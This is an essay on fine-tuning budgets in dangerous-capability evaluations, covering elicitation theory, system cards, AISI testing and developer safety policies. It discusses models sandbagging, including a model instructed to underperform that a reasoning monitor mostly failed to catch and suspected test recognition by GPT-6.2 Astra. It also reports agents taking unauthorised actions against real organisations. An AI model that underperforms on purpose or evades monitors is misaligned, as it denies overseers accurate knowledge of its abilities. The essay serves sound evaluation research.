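One reason to fine-tune a model is to find out what someone with the weights could train it to do. For this purpose, abilities that the fine-tuning teaches count as much as those it reveals, and the budget is too large only if it exceeds the attacker's.

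An evaluator may instead want to know what the model can already do, because outsiders can only send prompts or because the model might cause harm on its own. The deployed model won't have had the evaluator's training, so abilities that came from that training don't count. In this case, a budget is too large if it lets training add ability, which may happen long before the run reaches the attacker's limit.

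In the invented example, the answer to the first question is 55%. The capability the model already had could be anywhere from 40%, if training taught the whole 15-point gain, to 55%, if training revealed all of it. It could be even higher, because training can fail to reveal everything the model can do.

### Clymer's argument about what elicitation bounds

Josh Clymer makes a similar distinction in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting or modifying it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets one on what the model could do if something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour that didn't appear in testing.

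The first kind works if the evaluator's team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber lone terrorists and be more skilled. The team can't match everyone who works on open-source AI, but it can use the same published methods as the terrorists. The argument also assumes conditions stay fixed. When fine-tuning methods improve, a developer can repeat the test and respond, but only if the weights are still secure.

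For the second kind, a developer can prompt a helpful-only model. The developer then has to list the plausible reasons the model might underperform, and argue that helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. A general aversion to harm would probably show up during that training and disappear, but sandbagging on a few critical tasks might go unnoticed and remain.

The alternative is to fine-tune on the dangerous capability itself, which requires more assumptions. Evaluators must assume that a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, that the training signal penalises this underperformance, and that training removes the behaviour it penalises.

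Clymer describes how supervised fine-tuning can miss sandbagging or teach the model something new. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, the training doesn't address it. The developer could make the two sets more alike, but might then teach the model how to do the test tasks. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in a prompt. If a frontier model did so after training, that would therefore be little evidence of what it could do before.

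A model might also detect that somebody else wrote the demonstrations and perform well only while imitating them. Clymer suggests mixing human-written and model-written text irregularly so that the model can't predict which comes next.

Training on demonstrations doesn't penalise underperformance if the demonstrators are worse at the task than the model, or use a method that doesn't suit the model. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like humans might make them worse at the tasks.

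Even if the demonstrations are good, there may be too few of them, or the model may sandbag so rarely that the sandbagging hardly affects the loss. Some abilities may also be hard to elicit through training. For example, a model might be able to learn from a month of experience on a task because skills from shorter tasks carried over, and developers might have no practical way to train that ability directly.

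Clymer still expects training on a few examples to remove most sandbagging, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. If a model performs well in deployment but badly in a similar test, little information separates the two situations, so training may need little information to bring the test performance up to the deployment level. The amount of training needed is therefore a clue to whether the model already had the ability.

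### How little information was enough

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) limited how many of a model's parameters could change during fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

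One hundred 16-bit parameters hold 200 bytes, which leaves little room to store a new skill. But the parameter counts are upper limits on how many are needed, and the paper offers them only as a potential way to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it.

The number of trained parameters needed to produce an ability also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, by training only 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. An evaluator who tried only SFT could therefore mistake an easily revealed ability for one that required extensive teaching.

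A different approach is to measure how much information the model takes from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before first training on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

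Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model's loss falls steadily over the first ten examples and then stays flat, so its EDL is about 7.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 750 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the second model took in a hundred times as much information.

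EDL per example falls from the start when training reveals an ability, but it may rise first when training teaches one, because the model has to see several parts of the skill before it can generalise. Donoway and colleagues report changing the second case into the first by teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation beforehand, which cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

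*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the two patterns in several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example often unlocked much of its performance. The measure so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Its value also depends on settings such as the learning rate, so evaluators should compare models only under the same procedure.

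### Gains that the training data could not have taught

Improvement on tasks unlike the training examples is good evidence that training revealed an ability the model already had. In the auditing game, for example, training Cedar on a single science answer improved its hacking, and that answer can't have taught it how to hack.

Models that aren't hiding abilities can show such gains too. Taylor and colleagues knew their reference model was hiding nothing, yet training it on one programming demonstration raised its score on a group of reasoning questions by 10 points, as much as training it on a demonstration of those questions did. The programming example presumably fixed some ordinary weakness in how the model answered. A lack of such gains doesn't prove that training taught the model a new ability either, since a model may hide a single ability, as Oak did.

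Evaluators can also look for rare successes in the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as making behaviours more likely when the model could already produce them within a practical budget. Creation adds behaviours that the model could not produce within that budget. SFT and RL don't each fit a single category, because SFT can teach a model a stronger model's solutions and RL can only make existing answers more frequent in some cases.

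Their mathematics shows why RL that stays close to the original model does mostly the latter. If training maximises reward R minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the original probabilities p₀, the best possible result is:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the original model was right once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model is right 96% of the time. If the original was right once in a billion attempts, the trained model is right about once in 45,000. A large gain from this kind of training therefore suggests that the original model already succeeded occasionally.

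To check whether fine-tuning taught the model or revealed what it could already do, an evaluator could take the 15 tasks that only the fine-tuned model solved and give the original model 1,000 attempts at each. If it solves 12 of them at least once by a sound method, training probably made existing successes more common. This check would be useless for multiple-choice questions, because the model could guess the right answers. The evaluator also has to report the number of attempts, because the original model can produce more behaviours when it has more attempts.

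*eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes fine-tuning models without correct answers, on labels they produced themselves, after checking the labels for logical consistency. With about 2,000 examples, this recovered 91–99% of the gain from training on correct labels, but the gap widened with about 30,000. The larger set of correct labels may have taught the models something new, though errors in their own labels could also have held them back.

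### Comparing with a model that lacks the ability

Unlike the positive controls described earlier, a negative control lacks the ability that the evaluator is trying to recover. The evaluator can train it on the same data and for the same number of steps as the model being evaluated, then use its gain to estimate how much the data can teach.

Suppose the developer in the invented example has trained a control model from scratch, with the same size and design but on data without the dangerous subject. The table shows two possible results.

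| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Control, if the data teaches a lot | 25% | 37% | 12 points |
| Control, if the data teaches little | 25% | 28% | 3 points |

If the control gains 12 points, only 3 of the 15 points can be attributed to existing ability, and the best estimate of what the model could already do is 43%. If the control gains 3 points, the estimate is 52%. A developer with a 50% threshold for models that outsiders can only prompt would conclude that the model is below the threshold in the first case and above it in the second. An attacker with the weights could reach 55% in both cases.

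The comparison requires precise scores. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell 3 points from 12. With 1,600 independent attempts per score, the 95% interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 5 points.

Subtracting the gains also assumes that both models learn equally well from the data. The model under test may learn more because it knows more about related subjects, as in the multiplication experiment, or less because it already knows some of what the control has to learn. A much smaller or weaker control would make the comparison worse.

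Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, used a model with random weights as an extreme control. The best GSM8K score they could get from it was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the same model after pre-training, so the adaptation data couldn't supply the ability by itself. But a model with random weights also lacks the language ability needed to process the question, so this control can't separate mathematical ability from general competence with language.

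They also measured the length of the shortest program they could find that adapts a model to a task, including any data, prompts or extra weights it uses. These lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on GSM8K. The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to its score. Post-training made the ability much easier to bring out, but it included GSM8K training data, which may explain part of the effect.

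A control can also help a developer decide whether to publish weights. If the same training brings an older open-weight model to 55% too, the new release adds little to what attackers can already do.

### Why the speed of learning can mislead

A model can learn something new very quickly, as with Clymer's "2024" trigger and the tic-tac-toe game that models in the auditing game could win by copying a single demonstration. Capable models may also need only a few examples to combine skills they already have into one they had never used. Whether that counts as revealing or teaching is partly a matter of definition, but an attacker would need very little data either way.

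Slow improvement is just as ambiguous, since poor demonstrations or a low learning rate can also cause it. A password-locked model can serve as a positive control. If it recovers quickly on the same data while the model under test improves slowly, teaching becomes the more likely explanation.

Performance can rise sharply early in training as the model learns the answer format, then slowly as the skill itself improves. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend calculating EDL only on the part of the output that contains the answer.

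An evaluator can address both questions in one run by training up to the attacker's budget and saving a version of the model after the first few dozen examples. The later score estimates what the attacker could reach, and the earlier score, together with the control, helps estimate what the model could already do. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold and the evidence about teaching is unclear, the developer should use the higher score, because mistaking a revealed ability for a taught one would understate the danger.

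## What developers and government institutes report doing

With each major model, developers usually publish a system card, which describes the model's training, abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities at length but reports no fine-tuning on dangerous tasks. OpenAI used prompts, tools and scaffolding to elicit the model's abilities. It calls the results a lower bound and says that fine-tuning, among other things, could raise them.

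### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

The lack of fine-tuning hardly matters for cybersecurity, because OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level in its policy. OpenAI's experts gave the model up to 64 sub-agents and asked it to break into a browser and an operating system, without suggesting how. The model found previously unknown flaws in both. The operating system took less than 12 hours, and the browser took 29, plus another 12 because the first version lacked some of the official release's protections. OpenAI does not say how long it would have let the runs continue if they had failed.

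In biology, OpenAI rated the model High, one level below Critical, so a higher score could still have changed the outcome. The model did not cross the provisional threshold on any of the four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many requests of this kind, so for three of the tests it also reported scores from a helpful-only version. That version did slightly better on two tests and worse on the third (0.35 against 0.40, with a threshold of 0.60), so refusals do not explain the low scores. On the fourth test, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It received 5,000 labelled examples to analyse during that test, but its weights did not change, so the score is little evidence of what training on such examples would do.

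For the tests of the High level, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63.3% to 90%. A later product provides a rough check on that adjustment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training, but refuses less. It scored 78.3%, or 85% with its remaining refusals counted as correct. The model's score with no refusals is probably between those two figures, a range that also contains the 80% threshold. The adjustment was therefore cautious, but it corrects only for refusals, so a model that answers badly for some other reason still gets a low score.

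OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In biology, scores on the High-level tests fell slightly, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. A change in how often the model refuses could also explain the results, as could differences in the skills the tests measure.

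Fine-tuning could help to settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra is sandbagging. If a few demonstrations raised its scores much more than those of a comparable model known to be hiding nothing, sandbagging would become a more likely explanation. Reading a model's reasoning may no longer be enough to detect sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags by choice, but OpenAI concludes that the company probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

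### Anthropic's recent models

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested it before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, participants had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with help from Mythos 5.2. According to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed its next threshold. Because participants could only prompt the model, the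 exercise doesn't measure what someone with the weights could train it to do.

Anthropic has also tested whether helpful-only versions of its models could run an online influence campaign. It found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run one on its own. It ran the same kind of test on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1.

### The UK AI Security Institute

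UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, lists fine-tuning among the methods the institute was using and gives the example of training a model on questions and answers from the field under test. The institute added that it was far from being able to claim that it had reached the ceiling of what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

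The same post describes three tiers of testing. The first, automated testing, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If it turns up something concerning, the evaluators spend one to two weeks on elicitation tailored to the model, then possibly several weeks on the most intensive work. This saves effort, but a model whose dangerous ability appears only after fine-tuning could score low in the first tier and never reach the second. UK AISI recognises the general problem and treats the rate of false negatives in the lighter tests as an open question.

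UK AISI's later elicitation protocol is a checklist for running these experiments consistently. Evaluators first establish a baseline, so they can tell whether a technique has helped, and decide what kind of analysis they will do. They run a small pilot study before the full experiment. They also look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might raise its score. They record techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which saves colleagues from repeating the work. They also specify which kind of attacker the experiment represents.

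UK AISI does not list fine-tuning among the techniques in its public summary of the protocol. This is weak evidence that the institute has stopped using it, because the summary is short and refers readers to a longer checklist. The summary also warns about data leakage and differences between training and test data, both of which matter for fine-tuning.

UK AISI is much more specific about inference budgets. In December 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave them a better starting position than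 intended. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and UK AISI describes the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

UK AISI began joint testing in its first year with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The table compares these evaluations. "Not stated" means that published accounts give no figure or reason.

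| Model | Tester | Method | Size of test | Fine-tuning budget | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Prompts, tools and scaffolding; helpful-only version for some biology tests | Up to 64 sub-agents; successful attacks in 12 to 41 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | OpenAI | Fewer refusals | 32 attempts per question on the tacit-knowledge test | None | Not stated |
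| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | People working with the model on biology problems | 16 hours | Not stated | Time limit |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Safeguards disabled; hacking tools | 12 attempts; median of 73.1 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated |

The accounts of OpenAI's tests on GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5.2 are summaries of long system cards, so they may omit figures that the cards include. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own card describes the methods, so a missing figure is stronger evidence that OpenAI didn't report it.

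### Testing without the weights

Outside evaluators usually have less access than the developer. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. Black-box access only lets evaluators send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. White-box access adds the rest and allows custom fine-tuning. Testing time ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days.

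Evaluators who can't fine-tune a model can ask for a helpful-only version with the external safety filters switched off, which SecureBio received for GPT-6 Astra. They can also allow more tokens, build better tools, or put worked examples in the prompt. Access to the model's reasoning helps them tell whether it refused a task or tried and failed. Such tests can show large differences between models. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%.

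These methods depend on what the developer provides. In UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long cyberattack simulations. The institute also couldn't complete its tests of how easily others could monitor the model when it works as an agent. Prompting can also be a poor substitute for training, as Che and colleagues found with unlearned models.

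A developer can let an evaluator fine-tune a model without handing over the weights. The evaluator submits training examples through a restricted interface, the developer runs the training on its own computers, and the evaluator tests the result. The evaluator could learn how to get round the developer's safeguards, or could leak or misuse a more dangerous version of the model, and setting up the access takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts, temporary accounts and technical controls can probably reduce these risks enough. They suggest white-box access for models with a step change in capability, or when a decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, seems to meet that description, but OpenAI's account of the outside capability tests mentions no fine-tuning access.

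Even evaluators with only black-box access would benefit from knowing whether the developer's scores came from a fine-tuned version. Otherwise they can't tell whether their low results are due to the model's limits or their own weaker methods.

### Adler's criticism

Steven Adler (2025) argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers underestimate risk because they don't test versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that OpenAI was the only company to have committed to such tests, and that public reports did not make clear whether it was doing them. Adler added that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. Adler recommends intermediate improvements for companies that can't or won't do task-specific training.

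One commenter on the post, who had helped start work on dangerous-capability evaluations in 2022, recalled warning at the time that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of it. Colleagues had agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually.

OpenAI did train gpt-oss-120b for dangerous tasks before releasing its weights in 2025, but the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, fits Adler's description. There has been partial progress on other points. Developers use helpful-only versions of their models to deal with refusals, and METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

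### Cost and delay

Single demonstrations restored hidden abilities in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and a few dozen training steps would take little compute even on a much larger model. Expense would therefore be an implausible reason for a developer to skip a small task-specific training run.

The objection is stronger for a thorough RL run. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, while 12 attempts at the median price cost only about $2,000. Training a model to attack networks like that one would take many such networks, plus others held back for the final test. Running the training, at least, may be starting to take less human labour. In one test in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra gets a small open-weight model, one H100 and five hours to raise the small model's score on a benchmark through further training. An AI system that does this well could save time for both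 evaluators and attackers.

Delay is a more serious problem. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 18 November, about 11 weeks later. A month-long evaluation, as in METR's protocol, would take up more than a third of that interval. But a developer can start before the final version is ready. OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss. A developer could do the same with one version from each generation, then use quicker tests to check whether later models differ much.

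Some delay may also be necessary for safety. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models in July. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Training a model to be better at hacking could make such an accident worse, so evaluators need secure isolation before they start. This need is a reason to prepare earlier, and it also applies to testing a capable model without fine-tuning.

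### Whether ordinary training has already done the work

Developers already train frontier models extensively with RL on programming, research and computer use, so they could argue that a short extra run would add little. The small gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss support this argument only weakly, because OpenAI had few hacking challenges and has published little about the runs.

In cybersecurity, the newest models are already so capable that it hardly matters whether evaluators fine-tune them. But in biology, developers deliberately train models to avoid some of the relevant tasks, and general training has not produced consistent gains. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, while the generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. GPT-6 Astra may have lacked the skill or misunderstood the task. OpenAI also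 found flaws in the test. Fine-tuning on a few examples would have been an easy way to rule out a misunderstanding, and broad earlier training can't substitute for that check.

### Whether closed models face weaker attackers

Most attackers can't train closed models, which is the best reason to fine-tune them less than open ones. This justifies a smaller budget than OpenAI assumed for an attacker fine-tuning gpt-oss, but not a budget of zero, because even a small run can reveal abilities that the model is hiding or that a prompt might also bring out.

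Access to closed models can also widen quickly. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after restricting a model with comparable cyber capabilities to vetted security teams. It kept stricter limits on high-risk requests. Infobae reports that these limits made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work. The limits protect against misuse by ordinary users but would not stop someone who stole the weights.

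Attackers may not need to steal closed models if open-weight models soon match them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025. UK AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do, anyone will be able to download and fine-tune a model as capable as today's closed ones within about half a year. A developer that fine-tuned its closed model now would give defenders an early estimate of what attackers could soon do with an open one.

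## What safety policies, codes and laws specify

The main safety policies, codes and laws leave the fine-tuning budget almost entirely to the developer. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on dangerous tasks before releasing it but reported no such training for GPT-6 Astra, and both decisions are consistent with the policy it adopted in 2025. Anthropic's first policy specified a share of training cost, but Anthropic removed the figure after about a year.

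We can compare these texts on five points: whether the developer must fine-tune the model, whose resources it must match, how much it must spend, when it may stop, and whether it must forecast later gains.

### Anthropic's rules in 2023

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost could make it dangerous. Anthropic (2023) reasoned that an attacker could almost certainly undo a model's refusal training within that 1%, so whether the model refused dangerous requests was likely irrelevant to whether it needed them. The company promised to test with close to its best elicitation techniques, in case somebody stole the model.

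Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also committed to fine-tuning and testing models partway through training. Before each training run, it would make a non-binding forecast of the model's capabilities to inform people such as executives and the board.

The most detailed instructions covered a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take an expert 2 to 8 hours, and planned to train the model on similar but not identical ones. Each attempt could use about $1,000 of inference, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Evaluators could end an attempt early if the model was clearly making no progress. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries,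 and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The full set would have cost at most about $50,000 to run.

Anthropic's rule counted one success in ten attempts as a pass, as a rough allowance for elicitation the company had not done. Anthropic expected that somebody could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. The rule would still have missed some models with a 10% success rate, because such a model fails all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

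Anthropic also planned for cases where it discovered under-elicitation after release. If a deployed model proved able to pass the tests, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

### Why Anthropic dropped the figure

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, replaced the 1% figure and the sixfold safety buffer with two general requirements. Anthropic had to match the effort it expected from attackers, and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. Anthropic explains in the changelog that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict exactly how large a buffer a model needed.

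The company also extended the testing interval from three months to six. The shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

At the same time, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls on its page of policy updates. Its latest evaluations had finished three days late, some had left out basic techniques such as picking the best of several answers, and the tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better compliance tracking.

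The late tests and the missing buffer were discovered because the first version contained numbers. The review doesn't mention how much Anthropic spent on fine-tuning. The policy never required Anthropic to spend the full 1%, so spending less would not have been a breach.

### Matching realistic attackers in version 2.2

Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, covered elicitation in much more detail than its successors. Anthropic had to demonstrate that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". It also had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, so it had to test versions without safety training.

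The word "extrapolate" allowed Anthropic to spend less than the attacker. But published RL forecasts support extrapolating to only two or three times the evaluator's budget. On that evidence, a developer worried about an attacker with $1 million would need to spend at least $330,000 to $500,000 on training to rely on a forecast.

At a minimum, Anthropic had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. It also had to consider what an attacker might gain from fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting, but it did not have to train the model on the dangerous task itself. For a biology evaluation, Anthropic could meet the minimum without any extra training on biology.

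The policy also required Anthropic to account only for advances in "widely accessible" techniques, which it defined as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. An attacker limited to these techniques is arguably weaker than the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who had good RL infrastructure.

Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model's results on relevant automated tests improved as much as they would with four times the effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It aimed to finish within about a month, which in practice limited how much training it could do. It also had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of testing.

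The strongest part of version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was its burden of proof. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. An evaluation that stopped too early to be convincing would therefore lead to stronger safeguards.

### What remains in version 3.4

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, because the level of catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer. This helps explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to apply certain safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. It does not justify dropping detailed elicitation requirements, since a developer can measure its own models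 thoroughly whatever its competitors do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no equivalent of the earlier elicitation criteria. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include capability evaluations of the models it covers and the reasoning behind Anthropic's conclusions about risk. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The rules for Risk Reports don't mention fine-tuning, budgets or matching an attacker's resources.

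The policy does describe an attacker elsewhere, in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns what the model could help a "well-resourced team" do, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top institutions. Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong argument that such attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. Making that argument convincingly could require extensive fine-tuning, but the policy leaves that to the company's judgement.

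Anthropic has promised to follow the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or to report noteworthy changes. The promise does not cover test methods, so fine-tuning a model for one report does not commit Anthropic to doing so for the next. The company may redact details of its training methods from the public version of a report.

Outside reviewers could fill some of these gaps. They receive nearly unredacted reports and must comment on whether the information is sufficient and the analysis rigorous. Outside review is required only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, requests it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the reviewer has little to check about fine-tuning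 because there is no set procedure for it.

### Other developers' policies

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, METR found commitments on elicitation in seven: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi), Microsoft and Amazon.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is one of the few safety policies that directly address when to fine-tune. OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, by using the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It adjusts this effort to the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model when it plans to release the weights. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

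This explains the difference between gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra. It also narrows OpenAI's commitment to test specially trained versions of its models, a commitment Steven Adler described as unique to the company. The policy does not cover an attacker who steals a closed model's weights.

Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework goes further by listing fine-tuning on the capability under test, alongside better prompts and tools, as a way to elicit a closed or open model's full ability. Microsoft also expects its evaluators to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the relevant attackers, much as Anthropic did in version 2.2.

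In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its 2025 framework, the company seeks to give models suitable scaffolding and other enhancements, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. This goal is broader than matching attackers, who are a minority of those people, but the framework sets no budget for it.

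Meta prepares the model version it tests to account for the tools and scaffolding a particular attacker might use. Amazon aims to find the outer limits of a model's dangerous capabilities. Neither company's 2025 framework specifies how much fine-tuning to do. Amazon's goal is more ambitious, but an outsider cannot tell how Amazon would know it had reached those limits.

### How SaferAI scored the policies

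SaferAI scored the same twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A developer does well on the elicitation criterion if it justifies why its methods would set an upper limit on what potential attackers could get out of the model. SaferAI also looks for details such as the amount of compute used for fine-tuning. The table gives the scores on this criterion and two related ones for the seven policies that scored above zero.

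| Policy | Matching attackers' elicitation | Frequency of testing | Allowing for later enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The other five (xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored zero on matching attackers. Naver still scored 90% on frequency because it tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, which shows that a policy can be precise about when to test without indicating how much effort testers should make.

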